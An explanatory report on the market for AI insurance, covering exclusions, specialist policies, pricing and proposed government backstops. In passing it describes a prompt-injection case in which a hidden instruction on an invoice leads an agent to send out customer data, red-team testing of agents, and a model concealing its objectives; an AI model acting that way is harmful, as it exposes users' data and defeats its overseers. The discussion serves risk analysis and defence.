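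Insurers can pay more than $20 billion for one event. They have done so after a single hurricane, because the claims were spread over many policies and reinsurers. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for events that cost more than about $50 billion. The once-a-century failure in the earlier example, at $3.2 billion, is far below either figure.

Even without an AI exclusion, ordinary policies would not cover many of the worst AI scenarios. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent shut down a regional power grid and 10,000 shops lost their frozen food, insurers could deny the shops' claims under the infrastructure exclusion.

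These exclusions are much older than today's AI models, so they are not evidence of what insurers think about AI. They also let an insurer sell AI cover while bearing little of the risk of the disasters that most worry AI researchers. Those disasters are the main reason people propose a government backstop.

### What a refusal to insure signals

Insurers usually respond to a high risk by charging a high price, so an insurer's refusal to cover AI needs some explanation beyond the danger. If an insurer were confident that a company had a 20% chance of a $1 million loss, it could charge a little over $200,000 and let the company decide whether to buy the cover.

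One explanation is missing data. The Geneva Association says that generative AI fails in ways with few historical precedents. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that reinsurance brokers find it hard to estimate losses from widely used models with existing methods. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on the same three providers.

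Missing data has much the same effect on an insurer's results as a shared failure. Suppose the insurer with 10,000 policies doesn't know whether the chance of a claim is 0.5% or 1.5%, and considers both equally likely. Its best estimate is still 1%, but it will pay either about $50 million or about $150 million, because the same error applies to every policy. The standard deviation is about $51 million, almost the same as for the shared failure that added claims from 5% of policyholders once a century. Unlike the risk of a shared failure, this uncertainty shrinks after a few years of claims, provided the technology doesn't change too much. Trout and colleagues doubt that the technology will stay stable for long enough.

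Another explanation is adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of the companies run their chatbots carefully and have a 0.5% chance of a $1 million loss, while the rest have a 1.5% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it might charge everyone $10,000. The careful companies, whose expected loss is $5,000, may decline, leaving the insurer with customers who cost it $15,000 each on average. It might then refuse to sell to any of the companies, including the careful ones. Trout notes that the opposite can also happen, when cautious people buy insurance and overconfident people go without, but it is unclear whether companies behave this way.

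Insurers may also be averse to ambiguity, preferring a known 1% risk to one that could be 0.5% or 1.5%. Competition gives them good reason to be. If three insurers estimate the risk at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, and the true figure is 1%, the lowest bidder wins the customers and loses about $5,000 a year on each policy. Economists call this the winner's curse. An insurer that understands it will add a large margin or stay out of the market until the estimates converge.

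The timing of the exclusions also suggests that they don't simply reflect how dangerous AI is. Trout and colleagues estimate that from 2023 to 2025, reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by around 80% over two years, shortly before insurers began filing exclusions in large numbers. The estimate comes from the AI insurance company where Trout works, and the researchers call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The fall is also less reassuring for an insurer than for a user, because an insurer that charges the same premium each year while its customer's use of AI grows 4.5-fold could still face twice as many incidents.

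Incidents may also be getting more severe. Trout and colleagues contrast Air Canada's small refund with the recent lawsuits over deaths. An insurer could reasonably worry about rare, very large claims even if ordinary errors were becoming less common, so high risk still partly explains some refusals.

The way an insurer refuses cover can therefore indicate why it refuses. Leung and colleagues found several products that advertise cover for hallucinations, which insurers would have little reason to sell if they mainly feared everyday AI errors. An insurer that covers a single customer's chatbot but excludes "widespread" events, as Chubb does for some AI losses, is probably more worried about correlated losses. Mosaic's complaint that large language models are a "black box" suggests that its concern is instead that it doesn't understand them.

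An insurer's decision to sell cover is an equally imperfect sign of safety. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey considered their customers' management of AI risk adequate, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions of different people, but some underwriters may be too optimistic.

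Insurers do not always need a long claims history to price a risk. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers were pricing accidents accurately by the 1970s, after very few had occurred, partly because they employed engineers and inspected the plants. An AI insurer could similarly test a customer's chatbot before selling it a policy. Testing would help the insurer tell careful companies from careless ones, but if they all relied on the same model, a fault in it could still cause losses at many of them at once.

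## Specialist AI policies and how much they cover

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The oldest is aiSure, which the reinsurer Munich Re launched at the end of 2018. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that aiSure had few buyers at first, but business picked up, and in 2021 Munich Re formed a team to expand it. Most of its competitors started in 2025 or 2026.

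These products show that some insurers will cover AI. It is harder to judge how well the policies protect a buyer, because most public information about them comes from the companies that sell them.

### Munich Re's accuracy guarantee

In the main form of aiSure, a vendor guarantees customers that its AI model will reach a stated accuracy, and Munich Re pays for the customers' losses if it doesn't. Customers don't have to prove that anyone was legally at fault. The first policy covered a model that detects fraud, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Carrier Management (2022) describes another, for TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric car batteries.

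Munich Re also insures companies against errors by their own models. Its *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes a bank that replaces its property valuers with a model. The policy pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. That condition could be harder to apply than an accuracy score, because someone has to decide whether a human valuer would have made the same mistake.

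*Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the insurer Mosaic began selling a version of aiSure to AI vendors in February 2026, with limits of up to €15 million. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Mosaic's Dennis Bertram gave three examples of a guarantee: that a valuation model will come within 10% of the sale price, that a quality-control system will find 95% of defects, and that a fraud detector will catch 98% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic writes the threshold into the policy and requires past data comparing the model's predictions with what happened.

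This is compatible with Mosaic's earlier refusal to cover large language models. An insurer can check a fraud detector's record of correct and incorrect results, but there is often no such record for a chatbot's advice. Munich Re, however, offers to insure generative AI too, including against hallucinations and copyright claims.

Emerj reports that Munich Re sets the threshold by estimating the probability distribution of the model's accuracy. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its model catches 98% of frauds, and the true rate is 98.5%. A customer with 10,000 frauds a year should expect about 150 misses, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the model would almost never exceed the 200 misses the guarantee allows. But for a customer with only 500 frauds a year, the model would fall below 98% by chance in about 14% of years. The insurer would need to charge the smaller customer relatively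 more or set a lower threshold.

For the larger customer, the main danger is drift, a decline in accuracy as the world changes. If criminals find a new method and the model catches only 95% of frauds, it misses 500, 300 more than the guarantee allows. If the insurer pays only for those 300, at $200 each, it owes $60,000. If the vendor has 200 such customers, the same drift could cost $12 million, most of Mosaic's limit. Leung and colleagues note that aiSure caps each guarantee, charges by volume and requires regular reports, which could reveal such a cluster of losses early.

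Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to frequent, low-severity events, unlike traditional policies against catastrophic loss. Mosaic's version leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to cyber and errors-and-omissions insurance, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

A guarantee of average accuracy can also fail to cover an expensive error. Suppose the water heater retailer's chatbot came with a guarantee that 99% of its answers would be correct. If it gave 100,000 answers that year, its 300 false answers about a rebate would be only 0.3% of the total. The chatbot would have met its target, so the guarantee would pay nothing towards the buyers' $1.2 million claim.

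### Armilla's liability policy

Armilla, a Canadian company, sells a policy closer to ordinary liability insurance. It is a Lloyd's coverholder, so it issues policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's, who pay the claims. Armilla announced the policy in April 2025 (Armilla, 2025). Chaucer leads the group of underwriters behind it, according to InsurTech Analyst's *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch pioneering AI liability insurance*, and Armilla names Axis Capital and Convex as other backers.

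The policy covers claims made against the policyholder over AI failures. Armilla (2026) lists the covered losses as financial loss from hallucinations, defamatory output, wrong decisions by AI agents, data leaks that involve no break-in, and damage to other people's property. The policy also pays defence costs and insurable fines under AI laws. The retailer's rebate claim fits the first item well. Because Armilla has added traditional general liability cover, the policy may also cover the claim by the customer scalded by a burst heater, which ISO's CG 40 47 would exclude.

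Armilla raised its maximum aggregate limit to $25 million in January 2026. Each policy includes an independent certification of the buyer's AI system, and Armilla says it draws on more than 500 earlier evaluations. It does not explain in its announcement how the certification result affects the premium.

The policy could help with the prompt injection case described earlier, in which a hidden instruction on an invoice makes an agent send out customer data. Under a cyber policy, the company might have to prove "unauthorized access". Armilla covers claims from an agent's "improper tool use", so it might cover customers' lawsuits without that proof. But if the agent pays a fake $400,000 invoice, the loss is the company's own, and liability insurance generally does not reimburse it.

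### AIUC's audited agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, combines insurance with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The standard turns existing frameworks, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's, into requirements an auditor can check, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Testers then try to make the agent invent facts, leak data or act dangerously. Fortune (2025) reports that the price of the insurance reflects how safe the agent is.

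The insurance covers vendors and their customers when an AI agent causes harm. Fortune's examples are a sales agent that exposes personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. Leung and colleagues give the limit as $50 million, the highest they list for any specialist AI policy.

The voice software company ElevenLabs announced that it was the first to have an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 certification. The certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. By comparison, customers have deployed more than three million agents on ElevenLabs' platform.

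If an agent passes all 5,000 tests, an underwriter can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.06% of the time on similar tests. At a million calls a day, that still allows for up to 600 failures a day. Most might be harmless, but real callers may also do things that the testers never tried. Passing the tests is good evidence that the agent rarely fails, but much weaker evidence that it will never make a $50 million mistake.

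AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it promotes the standard, tests agents and earns money from insuring those that pass. Strict tests could drive customers away. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have better incentives than other assessors because they bear the cost of a bad decision. This argument is weaker for AIUC, which Leung and colleagues class, like Armilla, as a managing general agent, a firm that sells and underwrites policies while other insurers supply the capital. Those insurers would bear most of the loss if the tests were too lenient, although they could also stop working with AIUC.

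### Cover for smaller buyers

Testudo, another managing general agent with Lloyd's backing, started underwriting in January 2026 and sells mainly to mid-sized companies. AgentInsured, an unsigned guide to the market, puts Testudo's limit at $9.25 million. To show how large AI claims can get, S&P Global's profile of Testudo cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which is about 160 times the reported limit.

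HSB, part of Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026. AgentInsured reports that it covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which is close to what CG 40 47 removes. It could therefore replace much of the lost cover, although Trades Coverage found no admitted insurer offering contractors a standalone replacement. The market is still growing, and Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports another policy for small and medium-sized firms in November.

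### Exclusions and disputes between insurers

Insurers advertise what their policies cover more readily than what they exclude, and the contracts are generally not public. Leung and colleagues found that no product in their study explicitly covers employees' use of AI tools without permission ("shadow AI") or a company's false statements about its own AI. If a bookkeeper uploads client files to an unapproved chatbot, the employer may not be covered, because its AI policy may apply only to the systems it declared.

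Specialist AI policies are also unlikely to cover the failure of a shared foundation model. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from a model provider's failure because they consider such accumulated losses uninsurable at present.

A company that holds both an ordinary policy with an AI exclusion and a specialist AI policy could also find that neither pays. The walkway collapsed both because an AI tool specified thin bolts and because the installers left some out. The general liability insurer could blame the AI and rely on its exclusion, while the AI insurer could blame the installers and argue that its policy does not apply. Because each insurer would be pointing to a real cause of the accident, the contractor could lose both cases if it sued them separately.

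In February 2026, Armilla and Chaucer introduced Vanguard AI, a package that should reduce this problem. Armilla supplies the AI liability cover, Chaucer supplies cyber and errors and omissions cover, and the two agree in advance how to divide a loss. The package would not resolve a dispute with another company's general liability insurer.

### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions: 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 pairings from public documents, with language models helping them find sources. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious answer if they could not settle one.

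| Public position | Pairings | Share of all pairings | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| None found, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | |

The 52.7% figure applies to the 461 pairings for which Leung and colleagues found a position. It is not the share of AI risks that insurance covers, or of claims that insurers would pay. The researchers call it an upper bound because they accepted sellers' own descriptions. A website might advertise cover for hallucinations while the contract pays only if a human reviewed the answer first. They would still count that as affirmative cover, and using three judges does not help when all three rely on the same advertisement.

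Four products also account for 56% of the affirmative pairings: AIUC has 44, Coalition's AI endorsement to its cyber policy has 41, Armilla has 30 and Testudo has 22. aiSure has the longest record but only 12 affirmative pairings, because its cover is narrower.

The count of exclusions depends on similar choices. Leung and colleagues counted ISO's forms as excluding only three threats, and Berkley's absolute exclusion 39, but they warn that ISO's forms may exclude much more in practice. If ISO's forms also excluded 39 threats, and the 36 extra pairings had previously been counted as having no position, the affirmative share would fall to about 49%.

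The study is better evidence about which risks insurers are willing to advertise cover for. Eight products claim to cover hallucinations, so it is hard to argue that insurers as a group consider ordinary AI errors uninsurable. But the advertised cover does not match the reported incidents very well. *Coverage Without Casualties?*, a companion study summarised by Leung and colleagues, found no cases of model drift among 3,054 incidents, although seven products cover it. Drift may be more common than this suggests, since a model that slowly gets worse at spotting fraud rarely makes the news. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

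### Premiums, policy counts and claims

None of the three main sellers appears to have published its premiums, the number of policies it has sold or the claims it has paid. Armilla and AIUC had been selling their policies for less than two years in June 2026, as Leung and colleagues note, so they may have had few claims to report.

aiSure has a longer record. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that this type of cover has claims experience behind it, but gave no figures. Munich Re has sold the product for eight years and expanded it, which it would have had little reason to do if losses had been ruinous. This is indirect evidence that insurers can price cover for well-measured models. It is less informative about general-purpose AI agents, which barely existed for most of that period.

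In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 90% of businesses saw a need for AI insurance, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. An extra 10% may not buy much cover. For a company that now pays $50,000 a year for its insurance, it comes to $5,000, which would cover the expected cost of a $1 million loss only if the annual chance of that loss were 0.5% or less.

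The survey also found signs of adverse selection. Interest tended to be higher among companies that use generative AI heavily or have already had a serious incident. However, heavy users may simply have more to insure.

### A retailer's loss and a developer's

The retailer's $1.2 million loss would use 2.4% of AIUC's $50 million limit. If the chatbot had misled 10,000 buyers instead of 300, the $40 million claim would still fit within that limit but would exceed Armilla's $25 million limit. For a business that uses AI, specialist policies can therefore offer enough cover for many plausible mistakes, if the wording applies and the business can afford the premium.

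A policy with AIUC's $50 million limit would have paid at most 3.3% of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and perhaps nothing, because the settlement did not concern a mistake by Anthropic's model. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, six times AIUC's limit. This suggests that the largest developers can buy more cover through a broker than the specialists advertise, but still far less than they could owe.

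A developer could not solve the problem just by buying 30 specialist policies. AgentInsured reports that buyers with good documentation can combine insurers to get $50 million or more of cover, but the same underwriters may back several products. Chaucer, for instance, backs Armilla's policy and also offers its own cover for hallucinations. It would have to limit its total exposure to one developer across all the policies it backed.

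Some businesses that use AI agents could also need more cover than the market offers. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC raised $40 million on the premise that trust is holding back AI adoption and that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. AIUC's $50 million limit would cover a quarter of that damage.

Trout and colleagues believe businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. The forecast comes from a group led by a seller of AI insurance, and such limits would be at least 20 times the highest now advertised. AIUC's staff do not expect ordinary policies to cover the worst disasters a frontier developer might cause, and have proposed separate arrangements for those.

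## Pools, mutual insurers and government backstops

Most proposals for insuring AI catastrophes start from a standard point in the economics of accidents, that a company has too little reason to prevent harm it could not pay for. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Suppose a developer with $1 billion of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million. A safety measure that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $5 million.

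Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the developer has to insure the full $20 billion, and the insurer charges $200 million without the safety measure and $100 million with it, the measure pays for itself. But the insurer has to be able to tell whether the measure works.

Some evidence for this comes from oil and gas. Trout cites the economist Judson Boomhower's study of a Texas rule that made producers post a bond against environmental damage. The rule drove out about 6% of producers, many of them with poor environmental records, and the small producers that stayed did less damage.

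### Which developers could not pay

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gave inability to pay as the first reason to require frontier developers to buy insurance. A year later, Trout checked the argument against the companies' finances and concluded, with some surprise, that it fits small developers much better than the largest.

The most commercial cover that one company can buy is roughly $20 billion. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid an unexpected bill of that size, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Mistral, with revenue of about $30 million a year, and Cohere, with about $100 million, could not have. Anthropic and OpenAI would have depended on their investors' willingness to put in more money. Anthropic's share sale has since brought its funds to roughly $210 billion, so it could now pay too.

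A $1 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt Anthropic. A law requiring developers to insure against a loss that large would not help, because nobody sells insurance on that scale.

### Racing, reputation and overconfidence

Trout doubts that money is the main issue. He asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident.

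Competition probably matters more. A developer can win customers by stopping its model from inventing facts, but research into a disaster that may never happen wins few customers and uses money that could go into a better model. Trout cites reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how large the shortfall in safety research is.

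Developers also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused a backlash against the whole US nuclear industry, including its careful operators. Similarly, an AI developer that skimped on safety would keep the savings, while its rivals would share the damage to the industry's reputation. Overconfidence adds to the problem, because the developer that most underestimates the danger is likely to move fastest, even if it means well.

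These are reasons for a government to intervene, but it could do so through safety rules or research grants rather than insurance. Trout argues for using insurance because an insurer has its own money at stake and is not competing to develop AI.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

The main model for AI is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers had refused to cover nuclear plants at first, and power companies would not build them without cover. The act now works in layers:

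1. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, wherever the accident happened. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5% for legal costs, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, this layer holds about $15 billion.
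3. The two layers together, about $15.5 billion, are also the cap on what victims can recover from the industry. Above that, Congress decides what to do.

Suppose an accident costs $6.5 billion. The insurers pay $500 million and the operators share the remaining $6 billion. They pay about $63 million per reactor over three years, so a company with 20 reactors would owe about $1.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

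No US accident has reached the second layer. Three Mile Island, the worst so far, cost the insurers about $71 million. But a worse accident could easily exceed the cap. Japan's government estimates the cost of compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima plant at more than ¥15 trillion, or roughly $100 billion.

Payments in the second layer are retrospective, so operators pay nothing until an accident happens. Congress added this layer in 1975, and Trout notes that it did not lead operators to police one another. They began doing so only after Three Mile Island, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share lessons. They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. It insures only institute members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums.

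### Applying the nuclear model to AI

Trout's 2024 paper adapts the nuclear scheme in six steps:

1. The law defines a "critical AI occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might depend on the cost, the type of technical failure, the involvement of biological or nuclear weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure.
2. The developer is strictly liable for such an event, so victims do not have to prove that it was careless.
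3. The liability is exclusive. Victims can claim against the developer and nobody else, which lets insurers put all their capacity behind one company.
4. A cap limits the total. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would shrink the industry without making developers more careful.
5. The developer has to buy insurance. Trout expects the sums to be so large that insurers would have to pool their money in a single body. That body could then inspect developers and pay for safety research without rivals copying its work.
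6. The government reinsures or covers losses that private insurers cannot bear.

If a logistics company's AI agent shut down a regional power grid and caused $8 billion of losses, victims today might sue the logistics company, the model's developer and the firm that built the agent, and each would blame the others. Under Trout's scheme, the victims would claim against the developer alone. The logistics company would owe them nothing, even if its staff had switched off the agent's safety checks. Trout accepts that users can help prevent accidents but argues that their role shrinks as models become more autonomous.

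The nuclear model fits AI poorly in at least two ways. The source of a reactor meltdown is obvious, but victims of an AI accident may struggle to prove that a model caused it, even if they don't have to prove fault. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors to share the cost. If five developers had to fund a $15 billion second layer equally, each would owe $3 billion. Anthropic could pay that, but it would ruin a company the size of Mistral.

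### A narrow mandate

In 2025 Trout compared two ways of making developers buy insurance and argued for the narrower one.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Losses covered | Mostly everyday accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Can insurers exclude infrastructure failures and weapons of mass destruction? | Yes | No |
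| Can a developer use its own captive? | Yes | No |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for business under the broad mandate. They would do little to study the risk in advance, because they could sell small policies and adjust their prices as claims arrived, and they would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, such as the one OpenAI reportedly considered, and would not have to change their behaviour.

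The narrow mandate has the opposite problem, because ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell the cover. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit, but little above $500 million. The law would therefore have to create a new insurer. Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual and, if they don't, requiring insurance companies to form a pool that charges more.

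The premium itself would hardly affect the largest developers. At a rate of 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, only slightly more than Anthropic now takes in each day. A company that believes it is racing to win an enormous market is unlikely to change its plans to save that much.

The insurer would have power because it could refuse cover to a developer that could not legally operate without it. CSIS gives the example of US and European sanctions in 2012, which cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, and Iran's exports fell sharply. AI models do not have to pass through ports, so a national mandate would put pressure only on developers with business to lose in that country.

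### A mutual for frontier developers

Shipping also shows that a mutual can insure very large liabilities. Shipowners' mutuals cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) describes an older mutual, the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged building in brick.

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist propose a mutual for frontier AI companies. They argue that courts are too slow to manage the risks and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their spending on safety research.

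A week earlier, OpenAI had said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they are modelling it on the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers. A mutual insurer would also give its members a financial stake in how well each of them is reviewed, because a lax review of one could cost all the others money.

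Dattani, Kvist and Trout all work for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents. Dattani and Kvist founded it with Brandon Wang, and Kvist used to work at Anthropic, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025). Trout is a research fellow there, but *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) states that the underlying research was finished before Trout joined AIUC and had no AIUC funding. AIUC could gain from almost any law that made AI insurance more common, but Trout argues against the broad mandate, which would bring it the most customers.

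A mutual of frontier developers would be poor at spreading risk, so its main value would have to come from oversight. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at an annual premium of 10%, the mutual would collect $1 billion a year. A full claim by one member would use up two years of everyone's premiums, and a flaw common to all five developers' models could use up ten years' worth.

The nuclear industry's record is somewhat encouraging. When one plant's managers ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the owner's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. American Nuclear Insurers, an investor-owned pool, was already covering Three Mile Island when the accident happened. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals do better.

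Two differences weaken that comparison. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of outages, whereas an AI mutual would cover harm to other people. Also, power companies in 1980 mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing their mistakes, but AI developers compete for the same customers. A report explaining why a model failed could show rivals how its developer trains models, and members might vote for conditions that hurt a smaller competitor. Trout recognises the problems of trust and antitrust law, and argues that government approval would protect developers that cooperate on safety.

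Developers could also be required to cover one another's liabilities without first forming an insurer. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make AI companies share a bankrupt competitor's unpaid liabilities. It predicts that they would then monitor each other, and perhaps form mutuals as many large US law firms have. The nuclear industry's second layer of cover works in much the same way. Nuclear operators did little to police each other until after an accident, so the threat of a future bill may not be enough to make AI companies do so.

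### Terrorism insurance

A backstop is a government promise to pay losses beyond what private insurers can bear. The best-known American example covers terrorism. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 Congress created a programme that requires them to offer it and has the Treasury share the largest losses.

The programme applies once an attack costs insurers more than $200 million in total. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The Treasury then pays 80% of the rest. If an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums faces $600 million of claims, it pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $400 million, or $280 million in all, and the Treasury pays the other $320 million. The programme stops at $100 billion of losses a year, and its 2019 extension runs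 to the end of 2027.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, although the Treasury can recover some of its costs through a surcharge on policyholders. A free backstop for AI would keep cover available but would do little to reward careful developers.

Regulators could cheaply copy one part of the programme for AI, without any subsidy. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* says that the Treasury publishes an imaginary attack scenario each year and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. Regulators could, for example, ask every insurer what it would owe if a leading model recommended wrong drug doses for a month. The answers might reveal silent exposure that insurers had not noticed.

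### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout has proposed a backstop in which the government would insure disasters too large for private insurers and charge each developer a premium in advance, based on the risk it creates. The proposal appears in a 2024 paper, which Trout later summarised.

| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorism | Insurer of last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The plant's insurers | Private insurers | Private insurers or a mutual |
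| Who pays next | Every reactor operator | Mostly the Treasury | The government |
| Advance charge for the second layer | None | None | A premium based on risk |

A developer with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pay a premium of $1 billion a year for that risk. Showing that a safety measure halved the chance would save it $500 million a year. The government could spend the premiums on safety work, so the scheme might be useful even if it never paid a claim. Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and Trout describes the premium as in effect a tax on the danger.

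Setting the premium would be very hard. If one expert puts the chance of a $1 trillion loss at one in 1,000 and another at one in 100,000, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. Trout suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help, but concedes that they need considerable work. They would also be flawed for estimating extinction risk, because people who bet on extinction could never collect.

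Investors could also bear some of the largest losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for frontier AI. Investors would put up, say, $500 million and earn a high rate of interest, but lose the money if a specified disaster happened. A developer that investors considered reckless would pay more. Trout and colleagues list these bonds alongside a developers' mutual and government backstops, since none would be enough alone.

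*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes three layers but uses the pool differently. Private insurance would be compulsory, an industry pool would cover recurring, smaller losses, and federal reinsurance would cover the most extreme events. Private insurers already sell cover for many everyday AI errors, so the pool would be most useful for the extreme events that Stetler leaves to the government.

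### CSIS's four proposals

Because CSIS is mainly concerned with AI adoption, it starts from the problems of insurers and their ordinary customers. It makes four proposals:

- A national database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the system through which pilots report safety problems. CSIS calls this the cheapest proposal and the one on which the others depend.
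- A working group of federal and state officials to discuss AI exclusions before insurers settle on a new generation of standard wording.
- A layered federal backstop for correlated losses that private insurers cannot absorb, which Congress would prepare now but introduce in stages.
- Government licences for independent organisations that check how companies manage AI risk, along with standards for them to check against.

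The case for the database is the strongest because it would help insurers price ordinary errors whether or not Congress created a backstop, though it would help much less with rare catastrophes.

CSIS describes its backstop as modelled on the Price-Anderson nuclear scheme in one place and on the terrorism programme in another. Other developers would pay most of a large loss under the nuclear model, whereas the Treasury would pay most of it first under the terrorism model.

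AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the licensed checkers would have no money at stake in getting the answer right. It prefers compulsory liability insurance, with car insurers' crash tests as the model. This works only for losses the insurer covers. An insurer that excluded failures of critical infrastructure would have little reason to check whether a model could cause one.

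### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Compulsory insurance will not prevent many disasters unless insurers make developers more careful. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would, because cyber insurers did little to improve security. Trout recounts their argument that, after a data breach, insurers often bring in lawyers who keep damaging findings confidential. This can protect the customer in court, but other companies do not learn how the attack worked. An AI insurer might similarly advise a developer to write down as little as possible about why its model misbehaved.

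Trout's answer is strict liability. A developer that has to pay whether or not it was careless gains much less by hiding its carelessness. This is a good but partial reply, because the developer would still gain by hiding evidence that its model caused the harm.

Strict liability would also address a danger Trout sees in having only one insurer. Courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every frontier developer might resist a better safety standard, because all its customers would then have to meet it or risk losing in court.

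Schwarcz and Wolff also argue that insurers would struggle to tell safe developers from unsafe ones. They expect premiums to depend on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and the industries it serves. Trout replies that even crude premiums would discourage developers from deploying models too quickly. That is true, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size serving the same industries, so the premium would give neither a reason to make its models safer.

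Trout cites cyber insurers' 2017 results as evidence that insurers can price disasters: they paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, despite NotPetya. But by the estimate discussed earlier, about 90% of the insured losses from that attack fell outside cyber policies. The payout may have been low for that reason, rather than because cyber insurers had priced the risk correctly.

Trout's broader survey of past disasters is more useful. Life insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19 because they had planned for pandemics, while insurers of lost business income had not planned for them and suffered heavy losses. Insurers therefore seem able to price a rare event once they have thought of it. Experts have described many possible AI disasters in detail, which should help, but an insurer would still have to estimate how likely each one is.

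An insurer can set conditions for cover even when it can't price the risk accurately. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, and Trout suggests that AI insurers could demand protections against prompt injection. Such conditions work best against known attacks. It is less clear what an insurer could demand to stop a model from concealing its objectives, since developers don't have a reliable test for such concealment.

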